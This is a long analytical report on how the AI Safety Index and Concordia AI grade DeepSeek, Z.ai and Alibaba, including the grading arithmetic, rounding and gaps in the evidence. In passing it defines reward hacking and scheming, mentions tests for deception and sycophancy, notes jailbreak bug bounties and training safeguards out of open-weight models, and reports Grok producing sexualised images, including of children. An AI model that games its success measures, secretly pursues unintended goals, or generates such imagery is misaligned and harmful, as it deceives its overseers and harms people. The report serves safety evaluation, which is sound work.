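# Safety scorecards for Chinese frontier AI developers: how DeepSeek, Z.ai (Zhipu) and Alibaba are graded, and what the grades measure

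## Who is graded, who does the grading, and what cannot be seen from outside

An AI safety scorecard is an outside group's published assessment of how well a company, or one of its models, guards against serious harm. These scorecards cover frontier AI developers, the companies that build general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The best-known scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) ("the Index"), a recurring report in which outside experts give AI companies letter grades for safety practice. Its fourth edition, Summer 2026, covers nine companies, including three Chinese ones, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

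Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, tests and scores individual models. It also describes Chinese companies' safety practices in reports and a newsletter, but it does not give companies letter grades as the Index does.

As outsiders, both organisations can read what a developer publishes and question its models, but they cannot see how much money, staff time and computing power it devotes to making those models safe. A reader who treats a grade as a measure of how hard a company tries is therefore partly guessing.

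### The three developers

Hangzhou-based DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund founded by Liang Wenfeng, and took no outside money until 2026. The first round raised about 50 billion yuan, including roughly 20 billion from Liang himself and 15 billion from Tencent and the battery maker CATL together, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (2026). The second round, in the autumn, raised 105.5 billion yuan (about $15.8 billion), with about 27% from state investors, up from 2% in the first, according to a report by The Information relayed in 杨 (2026), *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光*. DeepSeek had given no details of the round by 20 November. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) takes the investors' names, including China Mobile and China Telecom, from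 company registration records. Preparations for a Shanghai listing have begun, but there is no date, and until the company lists, outsiders have no prospectus to read.

It is arguable which DeepSeek model counts as the flagship. According to DeepSeek's release list, V4-Pro reached general release on 13 August 2026, followed by V4.1-Flash on 10 September and an update, V4.1-Flash-1017, on 17 October. The update was still the newest model on that list in mid-November. V4.1-Flash is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters. DeepSeek offers it under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use, and *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) lists the October update among open releases.

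Z.ai, the Beijing developer of the GLM models, was called Zhipu in early editions of the Index, and its shares trade in Hong Kong as Knowledge Atlas Technology. It has roots in Tsinghua University, and its shareholders include Tencent, also a large investor in DeepSeek. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* draws a good deal on the prospectus Z.ai had to publish for its January 2026 listing. In the first nine months of 2025, telecommunications and other public-sector clients accounted for 43% of what Z.ai earned by installing models on customers' own premises. According to the same article, Z.ai tries to stand out among Chinese developers as the one that cares about safety in the international sense. It was the only Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary pledges on severe risks, at Seoul in 2024.

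Z.ai released its current flagship, GLM-5.4, on 23 November 2026 through its subscription service for programmers. TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) noted that, at launch, the company had not yet published a full technical introduction with the model's size or benchmark results. Z.ai has not released the weights either, but plans to do so "after completing necessary safety hardening" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.4*). This delay is a change for Z.ai, whose previous flagship, *GLM-5.3*, is available for download under the company's own licence. Its share price jumped in June when it made the model before that, GLM-5.2, open source (Chang, 2026, *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source*).

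Alibaba is a listed e-commerce and cloud-computing group, and its Qwen team is one small part of it. The Index lists the company as Alibaba Cloud, after the group's cloud arm. Alibaba's flagship model, Qwen4-Max, came out on 16 November 2026 with 2.4 trillion parameters. Stan (2026) reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that the company is keeping the weights private. Because Alibaba is listed, outsiders know more about its finances than about DeepSeek's. According to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026), AI-related products brought in 17.92 billion yuan ($2.67 billion) in the third quarter of 2026. Such figures don't show how many people test the models.

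In late 2026, one of the three developers gives away the weights of its newest model, one has promised to do so later, and one sells access only. These choices affect how well outsiders can check a grade. A tester can download an open-weight model without asking permission, keep a fixed copy, and let another tester repeat the work on identical files. GLM-5.4 and Qwen4-Max are available only through their developers' services, which the developers can change between tests. Those services allow outsiders only black-box tests, in which the tester sends requests and reads the answers. With downloaded weights, a tester can also inspect the computations inside the model or train it further. Neither kind of access reveals what the developer's staff did to make the model safe. Open release also creates a safety risk, because anyone who downloads a model can train it to stop refusing requests, and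 the developer cannot recall the files.

The Index stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.4 and Qwen4-Max came out too late to count. The Summer 2026 grades describe the companies as they stood that spring and don't assess the models now on sale.

### The two assessors

The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the Index, is also a campaigning organisation. In March 2023 it released the open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. It has strong views on how the companies should behave and chooses which evidence to give the reviewers, but the reviewers set the grades. They are seven outside experts, including Yi Zeng, the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

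The evidence for the Summer 2026 edition came from public material and a company survey. The public material consisted of research papers, benchmark results, and model cards, the documents a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities and tests. The Future of Life Institute sent companies the survey to fill gaps in the public record, such as on whistleblower protection. The institute sorts all this into 37 indicators, or items of evidence, under six graded subjects called domains.

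Concordia AI is harder to classify. Its founder and chief executive, Brian Tse, described it in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Chinese AI* as an independent social enterprise with three lines of work. It advises government bodies and sits on Chinese committees that set national standards, helps "some of the leading AI labs and companies" develop safety frameworks, and convenes international meetings. Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute, jointly wrote a framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose models.

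Tse's description names no corporate clients, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba is among the companies Concordia AI advises. It is also unclear who funds the organisation. Both gaps affect how far its scores can be trusted. An assessor that advises developers may understand their work better than an outsider would, but may also be more reluctant to embarrass them. There is no sign that this has biased any result.

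The two assessors also have a slight personal link. SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a short official biography, lists Tse as a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Robert Trager, one of the Index's seven reviewers, leads work on international governance. The field is small, and it would be a mistake to treat agreement between the Index and Concordia AI as fully independent.

Concordia AI publishes test results and descriptive reports. The test results appear on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, a website that covers models from many developers and whose second version went live on 19 July 2026. The descriptive reports are an annual report on the state of AI safety in China and the newsletter *AI Safety in China*, which covered topics including Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 and a new safety department at ByteDance in the autumn of 2026. Only the platform produces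 scores, and those scores are for models. One of them, the Risk Index, combines what a model can do in a risk area with how well it behaves there.

### Inputs, practices, disclosure and outcomes

Z.ai's promise about GLM-5.4 is a convenient way to separate four things that a scorecard might measure. The promise itself, a sentence on the company's website, is disclosure: what a developer publishes. The "safety hardening" is a practice, something the developer's staff do, whether or not anyone hears about it. The engineers' hours and the chips they use are inputs. And if the finished model turns away a request for help with a cyberattack, that is an outcome. (Outcome here means behaviour under test. Nobody is counting harm in the world.)

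Any of the four can be present without the others. Z.ai could do the hardening thoroughly without ever describing it, or publish a long description of hardening it did badly. A large team could work on it for months and leave the model about as easy to misuse as before.

The table shows which of the four each assessor observes at first hand.

| | The Index | Concordia AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs (safety spending) | Not observed | Not observed |
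| Practices | Second-hand, from company documents and survey answers | Described in reports and the newsletter; no part of the model scores |
| Disclosure | Observed directly | Read for the reports; no part of the model scores |
| Outcomes | Second-hand, from benchmark results | Observed directly, in its own tests |

A safety framework, which comes up often in the grading, is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model shows them. A very simple one might commit the company to testing, before each release, whether the model can guide an untrained person through making a pathogen, and if it can, to holding the model back until filters block such requests. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is a real, much longer example. None of the three Chinese developers had published a framework by the Index's evidence cutoff.

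A safety framework is both a practice and a disclosure, which makes it appealing but slightly unreliable evidence for an outside grader. The Index's reviewers complained that several American companies' frameworks lack measurable thresholds or independent audits. They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. A published policy is good evidence that a company has thought about the problem, but it can't establish on its own whether the company would hold back a finished model.

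A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can help with serious harm, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, or act outside human control. For example, testers might put a model on a sealed-off network with a deliberately weak server, instruct it to break in, and count how often it succeeds. A refusal test measures whether a model declines harmful requests. Concordia AI has run one on DeepSeek's models, using requests that carry biological risk, but the score on such a test doesn't show how much dangerous knowledge a model has. Outsiders can run versions of both tests on any model they can access, but they won't know what the developer has already tested privately if it publishes nothing.

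These distinctions help explain some odd-looking results. The Index's reviewers credited Alibaba with better benchmark performance than they had expected but, on the same page, told it to publish a safety framework, so its outcomes were decent while its disclosure was thin. DeepSeek received a failing grade overall, as did the American company xAI and the French company Mistral. Yet in October 2026 Concordia AI's newsletter carried an item on how DeepSeek mitigates reward hacking in AI agents, where a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task. Evidently someone at DeepSeek works on at least one safety problem, but neither the newsletter item nor the grade shows how many people do or what resources they have.

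DeepSeek's failing grade could describe any of three companies: one that spends almost nothing on safety, one that spends a fair amount but publishes little of that work, or one that does what Chinese regulators require and sees no reason to write its own policy for foreign reviewers. A buyer, a regulator or a rival developer would respond differently to each of these, but can't tell from the grade alone which one DeepSeek is.

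## How the AI Safety Index turns evidence into a letter grade

Reviewers for the AI Safety Index give each company a letter grade in each of six domains. The Future of Life Institute converts the letters into numbers, averages them within each domain, and then averages the six domain scores to get the company's overall grade. Readers can redo much of this calculation by hand from the published figures to see which differences between Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek are fairly reliable and which are too small to mean anything.

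### Nine companies and 37 indicators

The institute mainly chose companies that have, or once had, some of the most capable models. Its staff checked the 11 April 2026 rankings on Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, and considered whether each company was still investing in new frontier models. They also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia.

DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at that point. The institute kept the company in the Index for "one additional iteration" because it was still investing in research toward superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. DeepSeek then released V4, too late to count for selection but in time for the reviewers to grade it, and much of the evidence about the company concerns that model.

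The other two Chinese developers can also receive a single grade based on evidence from both a model and its successor. For Z.ai, the material on risk assessment concerns GLM-5, while the benchmark results come from GLM-5.1. For Alibaba, the risk assessment material concerns Qwen 3.5 Max, and the benchmark results come from a preview of Qwen 3.6 Max.

Of the 37 indicators, 35 come from the previous edition. The two new ones, on major safety incidents and military use, are both in the Current Harms domain. The table shows how the indicators divide among the domains and the grades the three Chinese developers received. It includes xAI for comparison because its score lies between Alibaba's and DeepSeek's.

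| Domain (indicators) | Z.ai | Alibaba | xAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment (6) | F | F | D- | F |
| Current Harms (9) | C- | C- | F | D- |
| Safety Frameworks (4) | D- | D- | D | F |
| Existential Safety (4) | F | F | F | F |
| Governance & Accountability (4) | F | D- | F | F |
| Information Sharing (10) | D | D | D | D- |
| Overall score | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Overall letter | D- | D- | F | F |

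Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score, regardless of how many indicators it has. If a reviewer weighted the indicators within a domain equally, each of the four in Safety Frameworks would make up about 4.2% of the overall score, and each of the ten in Information Sharing about 1.7%. But reviewers don't have to weight them equally, and nobody outside the panel knows what weights they used.

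### What the reviewers received

When gathering public evidence, the institute's staff preferred companies' own documents to second-hand accounts, but they also used news reports and interviews with executives. On 20 April they e-mailed the 35-question survey to every company. Of the three Chinese developers, only Z.ai answered. The institute cannot verify what companies publish or write in the survey, and it acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are true.

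The staff then arranged the findings in grading sheets, one set per domain. For each indicator, a sheet has a definition, a paragraph on why the indicator matters, and the evidence on all nine companies side by side. For example, in the sheet on dangerous-capability evaluations, the entry on Anthropic's biological tests lists five kinds of test and describes how the company ran them. The entries for DeepSeek and Alibaba consist of the words "Not Mentioned". Each domain also has a short briefing on the relevant Chinese rules.

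Each domain's sheets end with a row of empty boxes for the grades and a one-line description of each letter. The institute intends these as absolute standards, so in principle every company could fail or every company could get an A. But the descriptions combine conditions that can occur separately. An F in Risk Assessment means "No credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled". A company that publishes no assessment, but whose models have done no known serious harm, meets the first condition and perhaps not the second, so the reviewer has to decide which matters more. All three Chinese developers got an F in this domain, and the letter alone doesn't show whether the reviewers saw uncontrolled harm or just had no assessment to read.

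### Seven reviewers and no fixed weights

The Future of Life Institute picked the seven reviewers for their expertise and for having no conflicts of interest. Its two-page summary describes them as volunteers. They are Robert Trager, Yi Zeng, the computer scientists Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Sharon Li and Tegan Maharaj, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth-led campaign group Encode. They received the sheets on 3 June, the cutoff date for evidence.

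Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several panel members share the institute's worries about advanced AI, so the panel probably graded more harshly than industry engineers would have. Those worries explain much less about how the Chinese developers rank against each other, since all three got an F in Existential Safety, where a reviewer's general alarm about AI should matter most.

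The institute assigned each reviewer only the domains that matched their expertise, and it doesn't publish how many reviewers graded each domain. Reviewers could weight the indicators within a domain as they saw fit.

This freedom can matter a lot in Current Harms, where four of the nine indicators are results from outside benchmarks. HELM Safety, a Stanford suite, tests, among other things, whether a model resists attempts to trick it into harmful answers. AIR-Bench, also run by Stanford, measures the share of improper requests that a model refuses. TrustLLM combines measures of truthfulness, safety, fairness, privacy, ethics and robustness. The dashboard of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, averages six tests, including one of whether a model lies under pressure, and lower scores are better.

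| | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | CAIS dashboard (lower is better) | Letter for Current Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 | C- |
| Alibaba | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 | C- |
| xAI | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 | D- |

xAI does at least as well as DeepSeek on these tests, except on AIR-Bench, where it trails by a hundredth of a point, yet it got a lower grade. The reviewers were evidently considering another indicator, the record of incidents. They criticised xAI for its model Grok's mass production of sexualised images, including images of children. A formula that weighted all nine indicators equally might well have put xAI ahead of DeepSeek, a result few people would defend.

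Alibaba's dashboard average in the table isn't directly comparable with the other three companies'. It leaves out a test of how well AI agents resist attacks, because there was no result for Alibaba's model. The other three did badly on that test, with DeepSeek scoring 90.9 and Z.ai 75.8 (lower is better). A reviewer who compared only the averages would have ranked Alibaba ahead of DeepSeek, but on the five remaining tests DeepSeek did slightly better, averaging 54.1 to Alibaba's 56.3.

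Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the Index penalises companies that release open-weight models. The complaint would apply to DeepSeek and Z.ai too, and it has some merit. One indicator in Current Harms measures whether a company stops users from training the safeguards out of a model, and a company that gives away its weights will do poorly on it. But the privacy indicator in the same domain favours companies whose best models customers can run on their own machines. Because the indicators have no fixed weighting, it's impossible to tell which of the two mattered more. Open release also can't account for most of Mistral's low score, since four of its other five domain letters are Fs as well, and one criticism behind them is that it has no safety framework.

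### From letters to a score

The institute converts letters to numbers on the scale American universities use for grade averages:

| A+ | A | A- | B+ | B | B- | C+ | C | C- | D+ | D | D- | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0 |

Most steps on this scale are worth 0.3 or 0.4 points, but the step from D- to F is worth 0.7. A reviewer's choice between those two grades therefore affects a company's score about twice as much as a choice between any other neighbouring grades. Most of the domain grades given to the three Chinese developers are D- or F.

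The Future of Life Institute appears to round down when it converts the averages back into letters. Anthropic's 2.66 earns a C+ (2.3), although it is much closer to a B- (2.7). xAI's 0.65 falls just short of a D- (0.7) and is an F. The institute seems to have done the same in its Summer 2025 edition, when Zhipu's 0.62 was an F. An F therefore covers every average below 0.7, a wider range than any other letter. DeepSeek's 0.47 is about two-thirds of the way up that range.

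If scores were rounded to the nearest letter grade, Z.ai and Alibaba would each have a D, xAI and DeepSeek would each have a D-, and only Mistral would fail. DeepSeek's failing grade therefore depends partly on the rounding convention.

The domain letters hide more than one might expect. Z.ai's are F, C-, D-, F, F and D. If each domain score were the lowest its letter allows, the six would add up to 0 + 1.7 + 0.7 + 0 + 0 + 1.0 = 3.4, which gives an overall score of 0.57. If each were just short of the next letter up, they would add up to almost 0.7 + 2.0 + 1.0 + 0.7 + 0.7 + 1.3 = 6.4, which gives 1.07. The same six letters could therefore go with an overall F, D- or D. (They also confirm the rounding. If the institute rounded domain scores to the nearest letter, Z.ai's letters could not produce an overall score above 0.82, and its actual score is 0.88.)

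Comparing domain letters can put two companies in the wrong order. Z.ai scores 0.01 higher than Alibaba overall, even though they have the same letter in five domains and Alibaba has the better letter in the sixth, Governance & Accountability (a D- to Z.ai's F). Z.ai must therefore have scored higher in some of the domains where their letters match.

Current Harms, the only domain based largely on tests of models, supplies between 32% and 38% of Z.ai's total score, compared with 17% if all six domains contributed equally. Z.ai's C- in this domain means a score of at least 1.7 and less than 2.0, and its six domain scores add up to about 5.28 (six times its overall score of 0.88). Without Current Harms, Z.ai would average between 0.66 and 0.72, around the line between F and D-, and Alibaba would average between 0.64 and 0.70. Both companies owe their passing grades in good part to how their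 models performed in tests, though most readers take the report to be about company practices.

### How easily the ranks change

When one reviewer changes a company's grade in a domain by a full letter, say from D to C, that grade moves by one point. If k reviewers graded the domain, the domain score moves by 1/k and the overall score by a sixth of that, or 1/(6k). The overall score moves by about 0.024 if all seven reviewers graded the domain and by about 0.042 if only four did.

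The published scores of Z.ai and Alibaba differ by 0.01, and the gap before rounding can't be more than 0.02. One reviewer changing one grade by a full letter, in any domain, would be enough to reverse their order, so the two are best treated as tied.

Other differences are harder to overturn. The table shows roughly how many full-letter changes, all in the same direction, it would take to overturn each one. Where it gives two numbers, either could be correct because the published scores are rounded.

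| Result | Points needed | Changes needed, 7 reviewers per domain | Changes needed, 4 reviewers per domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba overtakes Z.ai | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| xAI rises to D- | 0.05 | 2 or 3 | 2 |
| Z.ai falls to F | 0.18 | 8 | 5 |
| DeepSeek rises to D- | 0.23 | 10 | 6 |
| DeepSeek overtakes Z.ai | 0.41 | 17 or 18 | 10 or 11 |

A company would receive 42 grades in all with seven reviewers per domain, or 24 with four. To put DeepSeek level with Z.ai, reviewers would have to change about two-fifths of DeepSeek's grades by a full letter. One reviewer's whim could not explain a gap that large, and I would not expect a different panel of similar people to reverse the order.

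But a reviewer who takes a dim view of a company may mark it down in every domain. If one of seven reviewers had graded Z.ai a full letter lower in all six domains, its score would have dropped by 0.14, to 0.74, which is still a D-. With four reviewers per domain, the drop would have been 0.25, and Z.ai would have failed. So even the line between Z.ai's pass and DeepSeek's fail is less secure than the gap between their scores, and how secure it is depends on how many reviewers graded each domain, which the institute hasn't published.

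### What the institute withholds, and some slips

The institute also keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how far the reviewers agreed. A domain score of 1.0 might mean that every reviewer chose a D, or that half chose a C and half an F.

The published scores do give away a little. Z.ai's domain scores add up to at least 5.25. The three domains in which it did better than F can supply less than 4.3 of that, so the three in which it got an F must supply more than 0.95 between them. Since each of the three is below 0.7, at least two must be above zero. But no grade has a value between 0 and 0.7, so an average in that range is possible only if some reviewers gave an F and others gave something better. In at least two of the three domains that Z.ai failed, in other words, the panel was split over whether it should fail. The same reasoning shows a split in at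 least two of DeepSeek's four failed domains. (All this assumes that the institute took plain averages, as its description suggests.)

The institute acknowledges one such disagreement, in Governance & Accountability. Some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower at these companies. Both groups seem to have known little about how the companies work internally.

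The published material also contains several inconsistencies. The full report's table gives OpenAI a C, but the text below it gives the same score of 2.28 a C+. The C is almost certainly right, because it fits the practice of rounding down and Axios also reported it. OpenAI's grade in the previous edition was a C+, so perhaps someone forgot to update the sentence. Elsewhere, the institute's staff write that no company exceeds a C- in Existential Safety, although the highest grade in that domain is a D+. The Future of Life Institute's website also describes a scale of whole letters only, from A at 4.0 to F at 0, which doesn't include the D- that Z.ai and Alibaba received.

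These mistakes are mostly harmless, but another apparent one could have affected a grade. The sheet on safety incidents lists emergency measures under Alibaba, including a tested ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours, and cites the company survey as the source. Alibaba never answered the survey. The list matches Z.ai's answer almost word for word, yet it is missing from Z.ai's own entry on that sheet. The reviewers also had the full survey responses, and the published summary credits Z.ai with "meaningful incident-response infrastructure", so at least some of them probably knew the list was Z.ai's. But if even one reviewer gave Alibaba credit for Z.ai's measures, that could have changed Alibaba's score by more than the 0.01 that separates the two companies.

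### Judgement or fixed weights

The xAI case is a good argument against having the institute fix the weight of every indicator in the Index in advance. Whoever set the weights would have to guess what will matter, and few people would have guessed that a chatbot would produce sexualised images of children on a large scale. Fixed weights also reward box-ticking. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have all signed a set of Chinese safety commitments, and a checklist with an item for signing such commitments would give each of them full marks for it. Reviewers can use their judgement, and one dismissed the commitments as "generic".

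Fixed weights, however, would let readers check the result. Someone who thinks whistleblower policies matter less than refusal tests could change the weights and see whether Z.ai still beats DeepSeek. If a company's score rose from one edition to the next, readers could trace the rise to a particular piece of evidence. With the present method, they can't tell whether the company changed, the reviewers changed their minds, or a reviewer gave more weight to existing evidence. The institute concedes a tension between letting experts use their discretion and keeping them consistent.

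Fixed weights would still involve judgement, but it would come from whoever set the weights instead of the reviewers. That would presumably be the institute, which already chooses the evidence, so leaving the weights to outside experts at least limits its influence. The institute does, however, fix the weight of each domain at one-sixth of the total. It does not justify counting a company's plans for superintelligence exactly as much as the harm its products do now.

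The case for discretion within domains seems stronger than the case against it, because the evidence is so uneven. The secrecy is harder to justify. Confidential grades presumably help reviewers be frank about companies whose staff they may meet or whose models they may need to study, and on a panel of seven named people an unusually harsh grade might be easy to trace. But the institute could publish the number of reviewers for each domain, and the decimal scores behind the domain letters, without revealing who gave which grade.

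## Risk-management grades for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba

Three of the Index's six domains concern how a company manages the risk of severe harm. Risk Assessment covers the tests the company has run on its flagship model, Safety Frameworks covers its published policy for acting on such tests, and Existential Safety covers its preparations for AI that matches or exceeds human ability. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba together received seven Fs and two D-s in these domains.

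The leading companies did not do well either. None got above a B-.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | Z.ai | Alibaba | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- | F | F | F |
| Safety Frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D | D- | D- | F |
| Existential Safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F | F | F | F |

Many of the Fs rest on missing evidence rather than on known conduct. The Future of Life Institute printed the grading sheets as an appendix to its report, and most of the entries for the three Chinese developers are blank or nearly blank. The next table separates what the institute's staff learned from what they could not find out. "No information" means they found no statement either way.

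| Evidence | DeepSeek | Z.ai | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | No information | One hacking score, published as a capability result | No information |
| Outside testing before release | No information | Told the institute it had commissioned none | No information |
| Bug bounty for model behaviour | None found | None found | None found |
| Risk thresholds | None published | None published | None published |
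| Safety team | No information | "Safety Center" with 10+ technical staff | Nothing on the sheet, but reviewers credited one |
| Monitoring of models used inside the company | No information | Logging, analysis and live monitoring, by its own account | No information |
| Plan for AI beyond human ability | None found | Exists, by its own account, but unpublished | None found |
| Safety papers counted | 0 | 0 | 4 |

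Z.ai's column is fuller mainly because Z.ai answered the company survey. Its answer on outside testing is the only entry in the table where a company admits to a gap.

### Tests of dangerous capabilities

The sheet on dangerous-capability evaluations covers five areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming (a model secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend) and manipulating people. The staff found no evaluations in any of these areas for DeepSeek's V4 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max.

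The institute's staff found only two pieces of information for Z.ai's GLM-5. Z.ai stated that it had released the same version of the model that went through its final round of safety evaluations, but it did not describe those evaluations. GLM-5's technical report also gives a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a public test of whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. The staff added that this was "not related to risk assessment".

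CyberGym counts as evidence in Anthropic's entry but not in Z.ai's, because the two companies used it differently. Anthropic ran it alongside other tests, including one in which the UK's AI Security Institute had the model attack a simulated corporate network, and then judged that the new model was about as capable of cyberattacks as its predecessor. Z.ai published its score to show how good the model is. A score becomes part of a risk assessment when the developer explains what level would be dangerous and what it would do if a model reached that level. Readers can still learn something from Z.ai's score about how well GLM-5 can hack, but they wouldn't know from the F that the score exists.

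Getting a D- instead of an F did not require much. xAI got a D- for results on some ready-made question sets in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, plus tests of deception and of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The cited passages fill about three pages of its model card. xAI assigned no risk level to the model, and one reviewer complained of "gaping holes". If DeepSeek or Alibaba had any test results, they could probably have reached the same grade by publishing a few pages of them.

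Some of the six indicators in this domain do not help distinguish the companies. One covers human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments that compare how well people carry out a dangerous task with and without the model's help. No company had run one on the flagship model under review. Another covers whether independent experts check a company's own safety evaluations, and the entry is blank for all nine companies.

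A third indicator covers elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do, for example by giving it tools, allowing it many attempts or testing a version that doesn't refuse. A company that publishes no evaluations can hardly show how it made them thorough, so DeepSeek and Alibaba in effect lost credit twice for the same omission.

### Outside testers and bug bounties

Z.ai answered no to a survey question about whether it had commissioned independent organisations to test its most capable model for dangerous capabilities before release. (The printed survey lists Z.ai's model as GLM-4.6, apparently a leftover from an earlier edition, while the grading sheet lists the answer under GLM-5.) DeepSeek and Alibaba did not return the survey, and their entries in the same row are "No public mention". Z.ai's answer is therefore clearer evidence against it than the lack of information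 is against the other two, though all three received an F.

OpenAI, by comparison, named five organisations that had tested GPT-5.5, including the American and British governments' AI testing bodies. It gave some outside testers a version of the model trained without the usual refusals. The reviewers still criticised OpenAI because its own staff had been using the model widely for some time before the outside tests finished.

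An AI bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find ways to make a model misbehave. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards on all kinds of requests. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to defeat GPT-5.5's safeguards on five biology questions. The institute's staff found no public bug bounty for model misbehaviour at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

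An empty entry is stronger evidence for some practices than for others. A bug bounty only works if outsiders know about it, so if a careful search finds nothing, there probably isn't one. Companies can more easily keep outside testing quiet, since testers often sign confidentiality agreements, and they can keep their own tests quiet more easily still. The evidence behind the three Fs is therefore strongest on bug bounties and weakest on dangerous-capability evaluations, which matter more.

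### What reviewers look for in a safety framework

The structure of the Safety Frameworks domain comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that analyses and ranks companies' published frameworks. SaferAI also let the Future of Life Institute use the evidence it had collected, but the Index's own reviewers did the grading. The grades in this domain are therefore separate from SaferAI's own published ratings, which were last updated in July 2026.

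SaferAI's scheme has four parts, which serve as the domain's four indicators:

- Risk identification: whether the company lists the known dangers, searches for unknown ones, and works out how each could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk the company will accept, and what measurements would show that a model has gone past that point.
- Risk treatment: the safeguards, such as protecting a model's weights from theft or filtering its answers, and whether the company keeps checking that they work.
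- Risk governance: who makes the decisions, who can challenge them, and who audits the result.

Risk analysis, the most technical part, pairs a key risk indicator, which measures how dangerous a model has become, with a key control indicator, which measures how well a safeguard works. Together they form an if-then rule. In a hypothetical example, a company might decide that if a model completes more than a fifth of a set of realistic hacking tasks, its filters must block 99% of hacking requests before the model can be released. A rule like this would let outsiders judge whether the company had followed it.

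Real frameworks are usually vaguer, and rarely specify the test result that would trigger a safeguard. The reviewers marked all the companies down for this. Several frameworks do quantify the harm they aim to prevent. OpenAI's defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while xAI's threshold is more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Google DeepMind's recommends a level of security for the model's weights at each dangerous level of capability.

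DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had no framework of their own for the reviewers to examine. The sheets divide the four indicators into 13 smaller headings, and 12 of these have one entry shared by all three companies. Seven of the shared entries paraphrase or quote industry commitments that all three have signed, and the other five read "Not applicable". The reviewers therefore had almost no information on this subject to distinguish the companies.

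If one of the three companies publishes a framework after the Index's June cutoff, its grade here will be out of date, so it is worth checking the company's website before relying on the D-s and the F.

### Credit for signatures and safety teams

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, published the industry commitments in December 2024. Signatories promise to put someone in charge of AI safety, set up specialist teams, define "realistic safety risk baselines", run regular penetration tests, and tell the public what their models can and cannot do. They also promise to assess how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields", which is the closest the quoted passages come to mentioning weapons or loss of control.

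None of the passages on the sheets contains a number, a named test, or a threshold for holding a model back. The promise about evaluating language models mentions industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. Testing in these areas is sensible, but it mostly concerns whether a model is reliable in ordinary use. The institute's staff told the reviewers under multiple headings that the commitments were "just for reference".

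The reviewers gave a little credit for the signatures anyway. All three companies signed the same text, so that credit can't explain why Z.ai and Alibaba got a D- while DeepSeek got an F. According to the published findings, the difference is due to dedicated safety teams at Z.ai and Alibaba.

There is little evidence for those teams. Z.ai's Safety Center has "10+" technical staff and works on preventing jailbreaks, building classifiers that catch harmful content, and controlling the live service. The survey question covered teams doing technical safety research, and companies were asked to distinguish product safety from longer-term work, but Z.ai listed only product safety.

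Z.ai's "10+" is the only headcount for safety staff on the sheet. OpenAI and Anthropic, at the top of the table, named their safety teams but did not say how many people work in them. Z.ai's figure is unverified and has no upper limit.

For Alibaba, the same sheet has "Not applicable" where it lists a team for Z.ai. The published summary nevertheless credits Alibaba with a "two-layered safety strategy", with one layer in the Qwen team and the other in the group's security team. The reviewers must have taken this from another sheet or from their own knowledge. DeepSeek may have people doing similar work whom the reviewers didn't know about, so the gap between its F and Alibaba's D- in this domain is weak evidence of which company is more careful.

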